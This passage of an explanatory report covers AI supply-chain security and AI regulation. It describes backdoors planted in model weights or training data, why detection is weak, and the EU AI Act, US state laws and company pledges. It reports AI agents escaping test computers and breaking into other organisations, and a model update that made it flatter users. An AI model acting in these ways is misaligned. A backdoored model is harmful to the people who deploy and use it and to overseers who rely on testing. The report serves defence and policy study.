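Stolen credentials would be more dangerous if they gave an attacker access to a finished model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), published a week before the attack on the company's package, reports that its researchers planted a backdoor in a model by editing fewer than ten of its neurons, or calculating units. They did not have to retrain the model, and it behaved normally in standard safety tests. An attacker must be able to change the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could allow, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). A developer could therefore test a model thoroughly and still release a version that someone had altered after the tests.

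Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, said in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence", though he agreed that companies should prepare. His criticism is fair as far as the dramatic name goes, but anyone who publishes an open-weight model, or alters a copy and uploads it again, already has the access this attack requires.

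Downloaded models can also contain ordinary malware, which runs when someone opens the file. Security software can search for this malicious code. A model with poisoned weights may contain none, because the harmful instruction exists only in what the model has learned, and it may have no effect until the trigger appears.

Hardware is the least explored point of entry. A supplier could in principle build a flaw into a chip or its control software, but some of the clearest public evidence concerns rented machines that several customers share. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack in which one user's program changes bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics card that also holds another user's model. Changing a single bit could reduce an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. A developer would probably notice such severe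 damage quickly, and the researchers did not use the method to plant a backdoor.

The small number of known attacks on models may not reflect how often they happen. Banerjee suggests that the most successful sabotage stays secret, since victims don't like to admit it and attackers have no reason to reveal it. A developer that finds a backdoor in its model should therefore tell its customers and also other developers, who may have bought data from the same vendor or installed the same package.

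## What must a developer do to secure its data and suppliers?

A developer can make it harder to tamper with its data, software or weights, catch more of the tampering, and keep records that limit the damage when an attempt succeeds, but it can't stop every attempt. Many of the methods come from ordinary software security, where the usual worry is that someone has altered a good file. They help much less against data that was already harmful when the developer received it.

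### Where the data came from

Provenance is a checkable record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since. For a set of sample answers about medicines, the record would list the vendor, the contractor who wrote each answer, and anyone who edited it. If one contractor turns out to have planted bad examples, the developer can find everything else that contractor wrote and every model trained on it. Without the record, the developer might have to discard everything the vendor supplied.

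Web pages are harder to trace. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with five other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, recommends that people who compile lists of web addresses attach a digital fingerprint to each item, so that anyone who downloads it later can tell whether it has changed. It also recommends that sites like Wikipedia, which publish copies of themselves at known times, copy pages in random order or freeze edits until reviewers have seen them, so that an attacker can't slip in a change just before the copy.

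Neither precaution helps with pages that the developer's own crawler finds, because nobody has checked an earlier version. The agencies suggest trusting such material only if it appears on many websites. That would stop an attacker who has one site, but the Pravda network repeats its claims on about 150, so the developer would have to count independent publishers rather than sites. This rule would also exclude accurate facts that appear in only one place, such as a newly reported drug interaction.

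*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises developers to record the provenance of their data where they know it and to document which data has no known provenance. Developers can then filter the data of unknown provenance most strictly and investigate it first if the model misbehaves.

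### What hashes and signatures prove

The digital fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method gives 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore check whether a dataset has changed by comparing two short strings instead of two full copies.

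A hash doesn't show who made the file, and an attacker who replaces a file may also be able to replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature deals with both problems. The vendor keeps a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key. The vendor uses the private key to calculate a signature from the file's hash. Anyone can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

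Suppose a vendor is preparing 10,000 sample answers about medicines:

1. On Monday a dishonest contractor includes 90 examples that plant a backdoor, about as many as Microsoft's researchers needed in their experiment.
2. On Tuesday the vendor, which has noticed nothing, hashes and signs the dataset.
3. On Wednesday an intruder changes one word in the copy waiting for the developer.
4. On Thursday the developer downloads that copy, finds that the hash doesn't match, and asks for another. The new copy has the right hash and a valid signature.
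5. On Friday the developer trains its model on all 90 poisoned examples.

The signature checks caught one altered word but let 90 poisoned examples through. They worked correctly both times, because they show only that a file is the one the vendor signed, not that its contents are safe.

The signature is still useful once somebody discovers the backdoor. The vendor can't plausibly deny having supplied the file, and the developer can check which of its models used it. If each contractor also signs their own work, as the NSA recommends for anyone who revises a dataset, the vendor can identify whoever added the backdoor, unless that person signed with a colleague's key.

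### Ten steps and three risks

The 2025 guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI systems, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but much of it applies to developers. It sets out ten steps:

1. Choose reliable sources and track where data came from.
2. Use hashes to check that data hasn't changed in storage or transit.
3. Sign the original data and every revision.
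4. Process data on trusted, isolated computers.
5. Classify data by sensitivity and control access to it.
6. Encrypt it.
7. Store it on certified devices.
8. Use techniques that protect privacy, such as masking personal details.
9. Erase drives securely before reusing or discarding them.
10. Keep reassessing the risks.

Most of these steps protect data from theft or later changes, and would have been relevant to the Mercor breach. Only the first directly concerns whether the data was good in the first place, so a developer could follow the other nine and still train on the signed, poisoned dataset.

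The agencies identify three risks involving the content of the data: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift. Drift occurs when the data a system receives in use gradually becomes different from its training data, as when doctors start prescribing a medicine that didn't exist when the model was trained. The agencies suggest that a slow decline in performance probably indicates drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to indicate an attack. This may help to identify crude sabotage, but a backdoor need not change performance until its trigger appears.

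Some of the advice is also outdated. The agencies recommend adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents still worked when clean data grew twentyfold. Adding clean data may help against some attacks, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

The guidance also advises customers to consider asking suppliers of data and models to certify that their systems are free from "known compromised data". A supplier could truthfully certify this without ever checking for poisoned data. Elsewhere, the agencies suggest that suppliers describe how they filtered their data and provide test results. Customers should ask for this instead, because a supplier can't provide test results without running the tests.

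### NIST's profile and its successors

NIST's guidance is a profile, or adaptation, of its general framework for writing secure software. It is meant for companies that make models, companies that build them into systems, and organisations that buy those systems. The pharmacy is in the second group when it builds its own chatbot. Booth and colleagues rate each task as high, medium or low priority and say organisations should adapt the list to their own risks rather than treat it as a checklist.

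Unlike the general framework, the profile includes checking data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for training, fine-tuning or testing. It assigns high priority to this practice, to protecting the weights from unauthorised changes, and to checking any model acquired from outside. It assigns medium priority to providing hashes or signatures so that customers can verify a release.

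Booth and colleagues give only low priority to archiving the records of each release, which seems a mistake for generative models. If a pharmacy reports that its chatbot sent medical records to a stranger, the developer will need the old data and training settings to find out why. Booth and colleagues themselves note that reviewing training data afterwards can help identify the cause of a fault.

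NIST is revising its general framework for secure software development. The draft, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), was open for comment until 30 January 2026. In April 2026, NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed the 2024 profile for generative AI, with no replacement. That profile predates the main experiments on how few documents can poison a model, so a new edition could usefully include more guidance on testing data of unknown origin.

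### Protecting the training run

The software that processes the data needs similar care. Pinning means installing only a specified version of each package, ideally one with a recorded hash, instead of the newest. A developer that had pinned an older version of LiteLLM would not have received the malicious release automatically. But pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review new versions regularly. Reviewing them is a lot of work because most packages are installed as dependencies of other packages. The 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus traced declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in thousands of other packages.

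A developer should also limit who can change a training run. Booth and colleagues recommend giving people and programs only the access they need, keeping weights separate from training data, and monitoring changes to models continuously. Developers should also separately store reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. To protect the weights, Booth and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring more than one person to authorise an action, and ask developers to consider preventing all direct human access. These controls would make it much harder for one bribed or careless employee to alter a model.

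The same limits should apply to AI agents that write code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents can install packages, run code and change the systems that build software, sometimes without a person approving each step. An agent that installs a malicious package could do as much damage as an employee who installs one.

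When training and testing are finished, the developer should sign the weights and check the signature whenever it loads them onto a server. This would reveal whether an attacker had edited a few neurons after the tests, as Microsoft's researchers did in their experiment. The check would miss edits made before the signing. It would also miss edits by an attacker who had stolen the private key, so the developer should keep the key away from the people and systems that handle the model.

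### Filtering poison and finding backdoors

Signatures don't show whether data is good or bad, so developers also have to examine the content. Filters can remove duplicates, text with unusual statistical patterns, and claims that contradict reliable references. O'Brien and colleagues could filter out dangerous biology because they knew which subject to look for, but poisoned documents may have nothing in common except a trigger that only the attacker knows.

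The NSA calls filtering at web scale "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical to prescribe precise methods. Its guidance gives no success rate for any filter. Even a high rate could mislead, because a small absolute number of poisoned documents may be enough to poison a model. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones. An attacker who needs 250 documents to survive could still succeed by publishing 25,000, though the larger attack would be easier to notice. The filter would also discard 100 million harmless documents from a collection of 10 billion.

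Developers can also test the finished model, but standard benchmarks didn't reveal the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted. Trying every possible trigger is impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years.

A more promising approach is to look for traces that a backdoor leaves inside the model. Microsoft described such a scanner in 2026. It needs access to the weights, so a pharmacy that rents a hosted model can't use it, and it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. Finding backdoors that researchers planted themselves is also weak evidence that the scanner would catch one planted by an attacker who knows how it works. Booth and colleagues give scanning for backdoors high priority, but a developer should take a clean result to mean only that the methods it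 used found nothing.

Because detection is so uncertain, developers and deployers should also limit what a compromised model could do. If the pharmacy's chatbot can send prescription requests only to the pharmacy's own system, a backdoor can't make it email a customer's records to a stranger. The pharmacy can impose this limit without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### Bills of materials and signed claims

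A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, and an AI bill of materials also lists models and data. In May 2026 the G7 cybersecurity agencies, in work led by Italy and Germany, published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (G7, 2026). According to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), it should cover models, datasets, software, providers and licences. The guidance is voluntary. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI says it expects the guidance to change as the technology does.

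TechInformed reported that the agencies want companies to use the new elements alongside the general ones because AI systems are still software. In July, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners updated the general list with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which replaces an earlier American version.

Such a list is most useful when someone announces a compromise. A pharmacy with a complete list could search it for LiteLLM and see within minutes whether it had the malicious version. Without one, it would have to ask every supplier. But the list doesn't show whether a dataset contains poisoned data, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the developer left something out.

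In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that developers sign statements, called attestations, about the data, code, software and settings used in training, and link them to the hash of the finished model. Other attestations would cover the file format, any embedded code and the results of security scans. Before an organisation uses a model, an automatic check would allow it, block it or hold it for review.

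In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads a model from a public hub. The model is unsigned, and its file format can run code when opened. The gate holds the model and lists what is missing, so the team can ask for a signature or a safer format. The procedure is sensible, but the paper only sets out a plan for testing it, so it doesn't show what share of attacks the procedure stops. Tan and colleagues also concede that the procedure can't rule out subtle backdoors.

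| Evidence | What an outsider can verify | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one the publisher hashed | Who made it and whether it is safe |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer was honest and careful |
| AI bill of materials | Whether the list includes a component with a known fault | Whether the list is complete |
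| Attestation of training | Who made which claims about this exact model | Whether the claims are true |

Cesarano and Monperrus explain that repeating the training and comparing the results can't verify a training claim, because two training runs don't produce identical weights. A matching hash therefore can't show that a model came from the process its developer describes. Customers of a hosted model can't even compute a hash, because they never receive the weights. They need an independent auditor who can inspect the training records and confirm that the developer is serving the model it tested.

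### How flagged models spread

Warnings about open models often fail to reach the people who use them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged. These were under 1% of the site's models, but 3,757 of them appeared in the public code of 5,040 GitHub projects. People had also used flagged models in 1,239 online applications and fine-tuned some into 419 new models.

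One flagged sentiment-analysis model had over 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 projects and 82 applications, and people had made 24 new models from it, only four of which had switched to a safer file format. Nguyen and colleagues then examined 1,156 code files for recurring patterns and found none that included a check of a model's origin or integrity. In 48 places, programmers had explicitly allowed a model to run code from the internet.

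These figures don't mean attackers broke into 5,040 projects. The flagged model used most often was a Hugging Face test file, and a mention in a program doesn't prove that anyone runs it. In the part of the study that examined how programs loaded the models, the flaws involved unsafe code, not hidden behaviour in the weights. The study is good evidence that people ignore or never see warnings, but it can't show how many models have backdoors.

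Users may also trust safety features more than they should. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in ways of sharing models that their makers promoted as secure. Each could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. One affected feature was called "safe mode", and the researchers' survey suggested that such names make people feel safer than they are.

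Model hubs differ in how much they check uploads. Hugging Face scans every upload for malware and uses two outside scanning services, while Kaggle, another large hub, doesn't publicly document any such scans. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that hubs and the makers of loading software often leave security to the user. That is a poor arrangement, because a hub could check a file once and save thousands of users from each having to check it.

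### How much care is reasonable?

Nobody can expect a developer to read everything it trains on. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need roughly 375,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1. Reading the software is no easier, since the projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured contain about 392 million lines of code.

Random checks are unlikely to find poisoned documents in pretraining data. If 250 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, staff who read a million at random have only about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Post-training data is much easier to check. If 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance of including at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it. Reading all 100,000 examples at two minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. A developer that spends hundreds of millions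 of dollars on training can afford to have people read them all, or at least the ones that teach a model to handle medicines or carry out actions.

A reasonable standard would therefore differ by training stage. Developers should have people review post-training data closely, and rely on filters, source records and tests for web data. Hashing files, pinning packages and limiting access take little effort and are well understood, so a developer that omits them needs a very good excuse. A developer that misses a subtle backdoor after using the best available tests deserves more leniency, because nobody else could reliably have found it.

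Smaller developers may object that even this is too much. NSA advises organisations that can't examine web data properly not to use it for now, which would prevent many smaller developers from pretraining. They could instead use a dataset that a better-funded group has checked and hashed. This would save work, but if everyone used the same dataset, one missed attack would affect them all. A small model that suggests recipes also needs less protection than one that handles prescriptions.

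### Who should do what

Data vendors can prevent some attacks more easily than anyone else, because they know who their contractors are. They should check each contractor's identity, record who wrote and edited each example, and have someone else review unusual work. Employees who only need to read the data shouldn't be able to change it. Vendors should also tell developers promptly about any break-in, and whether the intruder could have altered files or only copied them.

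The developer should put these duties in its contract and check that the vendor performs them. The developer can't pass on all its responsibility this way, because it chose the vendor and is usually the only party that can test how the data affects the model. If it picks the cheapest vendor and never inspects a delivery, the vendor's signed promise is a weak defence.

Model hubs should scan files before people download them, make the safest way of loading a model the default, and attach warnings to models derived from a flagged one. Hubs can't judge how every model behaves, but they can share what they know with users. Nguyen and colleagues note that programmers already get automatic warnings about known flaws in ordinary software packages, but that no comparable system has matured for models.

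The pharmacy has less responsibility. It should buy from a developer that answers questions about its data, verify the signature on any model it downloads, keep a list of the versions it uses, and restrict what the chatbot can do. Booth and colleagues suggest that buyers and suppliers agree in writing which of them performs each task and how it will prove it has done so. A pharmacy may lack the bargaining power to get such an agreement from a large developer, so the developer should publish standard terms that cover these tasks.

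### When a compromise comes to light

If a developer learns that someone has altered its model, or had the opportunity to, it should tell deployers which of the two it knows, which versions are affected, what the model might do, and which version is safe. The pharmacy could then switch off repeat prescriptions while the developer investigates, but keep answering questions about opening hours.

Returning to an earlier version helps only if the developer trained that version before receiving the poisoned data. Suppose a vendor delivered bad examples in March, and the developer released new models in February, April and June. With good records, the developer can tell customers to go back to February's model rather than April's, which might still contain the backdoor. Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to withdraw a model or go back to an older one, and preparing to work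 without it. For the pharmacy, this would mean having enough staff to handle prescriptions by phone for a few days.

Open weights need a further step, because the developer can't replace other people's copies. It can publish the hash of the compromised file, which lets hubs and users find exact copies. A copy that someone has fine-tuned will have a different hash, so the hub also needs records of which models people derived from the original. Those records are often incomplete because they depend on people declaring which model they started from.

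## What do laws and public pledges require, and are they kept?

Until recently, a developer that skipped its safety tests or did not disclose an incident usually broke its own promises but no law. That has changed for the largest companies. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has set duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The United States has no comparable federal law, so California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. China has regulated generative services offered to the public since 2023.

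### The main rules compared

The EU, California and New York identify powerful models by the number of operations (calculations) used to train them. The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. Training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it exceeds only the EU threshold.

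The EU column includes the Code of Practice, a set of detailed measures that developers may adopt to show they comply with the Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | China's generative AI measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue over $500 million a year | Much the same group as in California | Companies offering generative services to the public in China |
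| Test | Systemic-risk models, including by attacking them | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own published method | As in California | Services that could influence public opinion, before launch |
| Publish | Summary of training data | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | As in California | Labels on generated content |
| Report | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Incidents within 72 hours | Illegal content and illegal use, promptly |
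| Secure | Systemic-risk models and the hardware that holds them | Unreleased weights | As in California | Lawful sources and good quality of training data |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026; models already on sale have until August 2027 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2023 |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

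Suppose the father takes ibuprofen on the chatbot's advice and dies of a bleed. Under the EU's Code, the developer of a systemic-risk model would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was likely involved. In California, the developer would probably not have to report it. SB 53 covers deaths that result from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control over a model, and catastrophes, which it defines as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A wrong answer about medicines fits none of these categories, even if customers of a thousand pharmacies each receive it separately.

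The penalties differ just as much. Under the formula in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the hundreds of millions it costs to train a leading model, so the state relies more on publicity than on the fine.

### What the EU asks of developers

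In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give deployers enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

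A pharmacy in Dublin is therefore entitled to documentation about a model it rents. But the contents listed in the European Commission's *General FAQ* are mostly technical specifications, acceptable uses and the origin of the training data. They don't include error rates on particular subjects, such as blood thinners. To get them, the pharmacy would have to argue that it can't understand the model's limitations without them. Authors get even less from these rules. Kochetkov examined 40 laws, rulings and guidelines on copyright and AI, mostly European and American, and found none that created a general duty to credit authors whose work developers had used for training.

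Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that they will reach it. They must test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice describes how to meet these duties. Signing it is optional, and Meta declined, according to PPC Land. A company that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that it complies in some other way.

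Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned certain image, video and audio generators. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the law if it sells a system to generate such material. It also breaks the law if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material without significant technical changes to the system. The law firm doubts that terms of use alone would be adequate safeguards. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

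This gives legal force to the argument that developers are responsible for misuse they could foresee and hinder. The ban concerns intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so some of the pictures in which Grok put women in bikinis could fall outside it. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

### When does changing a model make someone its provider?

A company that fine-tunes another firm's model could in principle take over all the duties of the firm that built it. The Commission's guidelines limit this to companies whose fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields.

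The pharmacy is far below this threshold. For a given model, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the pharmacy would have to train its copy on about five trillion to reach a third of that. If its leaflets come to ten million tokens, it would need 500,000 times as much text.

A company that modifies another developer's model beyond the threshold usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the model poses systemic risk, however, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original developer can't use the threshold to avoid its duties. Under the rules described in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer's fine-tuning of its own model never creates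 a new model, however much computing it uses. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would therefore count as a change to the same model, and the developer would have to keep the documentation up to date.

The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms obligations they couldn't meet, but computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Someone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model, or restore the biology knowledge that its developer filtered out, for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. The guidelines don't treat that person as the model's provider, although other laws may apply to what they do with it. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it.

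### The open-source exemption

Developers of open models don't have to prepare documentation for authorities and deployers, or appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk.

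It also ends if the developer makes money from access to the model. PPC Land's examples are a licence that is free for hobbyists but not for businesses, and collecting users' personal data for anything other than security.

The exemption is based on the idea that people can examine an open model for themselves. This is more realistic for a university than for a pharmacy, which can download the weights but can't tell from them which medicines the model confuses.

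### American states and China

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and can be penalized for breaking it. This makes some of the company's promises legally binding, but the company still largely decides how strict they are. The developer may also weaken the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

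SB 53 also covers models that developers use only inside the company. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. This is sensible, since the early version of Mythos Preview that escaped from a test computer was in internal use at the time. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use, so a company could meet its deadline with a summary that contains very little detail.

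New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report an incident. Neither law requires an independent audit. Illinois's SB 315 will require one from 2028, which makes it an important test of whether outside auditors can find problems that a company's own staff missed.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on the auditing of AI systems. Both address a weakness of audits, which is that the company being examined usually pays the examiner. SB 813 concerns independent organisations that check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, it would have given developers certified by such a body a defence against some lawsuits, which could have tempted them to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report their misconduct.

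China's rules apply to small companies as well as large ones, and cover ordinary harms that the American laws leave out. They also require companies to censor political content, so passing a Chinese safety test partly reflects obedience to the government. The 2024 technical standard is unusually exact. Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

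Separate Chinese rules on human-like services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to addressing the widower's situation. The December 2025 draft required companies to check for signs of emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over when a user talked of suicide. No American or European law on general-purpose models covers dependence in comparable detail.

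### Theft or tampering?

Most of these security duties are meant to stop people from stealing a model, not from poisoning it. The AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. According to the security association ASIS International, the Code's security measures are intended to prevent unauthorised release, access or theft. The Code mentions checking training data for signs of tampering, but as one of its measures against insiders.

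California requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised "modification or transfer". This requirement would cover an intruder who edits a few neurons in a finished model, but not a contractor who puts 90 poisoned examples into a delivery of data, because the developer trains that fault into the weights itself. New York's law has the same gap.

The AI Act explicitly addresses data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The rules may never apply to a pharmacy chatbot that answers general questions. China's draft rules on human-like services also required companies to prevent data poisoning and tampering.

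A developer can therefore comply with the American laws without checking any training examples for poison. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to record the sources of post-training data, review the data and report any tampering. This would avoid prescribing a method that may soon be out of date.

### How the EU has used its powers

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office has also opened a complaint tool,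 a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The Dublin pharmacy could use that channel if its supplier refused to explain the model's faults.

The first serious test concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Euronews reported that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) relayed that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without confirming it independently. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

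On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

Some lawyers think the Commission would lose, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a systemic-risk model, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered every internal test, that word would mean very little. The Commission's case is stronger for models that were already on sale when the tests took place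 than for unreleased ones. A court may have to decide, and until it does, developers should assume that the Act covers tests that damage other people's computers.

The Commission may also struggle to find enough staff. Earlier in 2026, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Those 40 people have to supervise every developer of a leading model sold in the EU, and some of those developers can assign more people than that to a single launch.

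### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight commitments at the White House. These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, making it easy for outsiders to report flaws, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what all 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero.

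As with the Transparency Index, a low score may reflect silence rather than poor security. But the public can't tell a promise kept in secret from a broken one, so a pledge they can't check gives them little reason to trust the company. The wording was also loose, since a company can keep a promise to "invest in" security by spending almost any amount.

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies, and later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They agreed to name the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies produced frameworks. xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. After Google published its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking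 its Seoul promises.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

The criteria asked for more than the companies had agreed to, so a score of 35% doesn't mean that a company broke two-thirds of its promises. A more serious problem is that the frameworks generally didn't state the level of ability at which the company would pause development. The signatories had promised to define intolerable risk and to stop if they reached it, but outsiders can't show that a company has passed a stopping point it never named. Companies can also withdraw clear promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unconditional pledge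 to pause.

The newest pledge is the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 pledges because someone outside the company would examine the evidence. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and two months is too short to judge whether the companies are keeping it. The auditors' reports would be much more useful if the companies published them.

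### Statute or self-regulation?

Companies have good arguments for regulating themselves. Their staff know the models best, and a company can change a rule in a week, whereas the EU took over three years to agree on the AI Act. If a legislature had fixed a list of required tests in 2023, every leading model would now pass some of them. Companies can also do more than the law requires, as Anthropic did when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

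The argument for legislation is that pledges bind only the companies that make them, and only for as long as those companies choose. A careful developer bears costs that a careless rival avoids, and a law can require both to bear them. It can also give outsiders the right to see a company's evidence, access that the scoring studies lacked.

The compliance record supports a statute for the duties that change slowly. Developers should have to test before release, report serious harm, protect people who raise concerns and give an independent auditor access, whichever model they sell. The exact tests can go in a code that experts revise every year or so, roughly as in the EU. Small developers of weak models could be exempt from most of these rules, as they already are in California.

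Self-regulation would still matter because no regulator can foresee every danger. But a company that wants the public to rely on its promises should state them precisely enough that outsiders can tell when it breaks one.

### A single American rule

Developers would prefer one set of rules for the whole United States. At a debate on 1 December, described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that conflicting state requirements hurt small businesses most and may lead some services to withdraw from a state. One of his examples was online safety laws that require age checks but restrict the personal information companies could use to carry them out.

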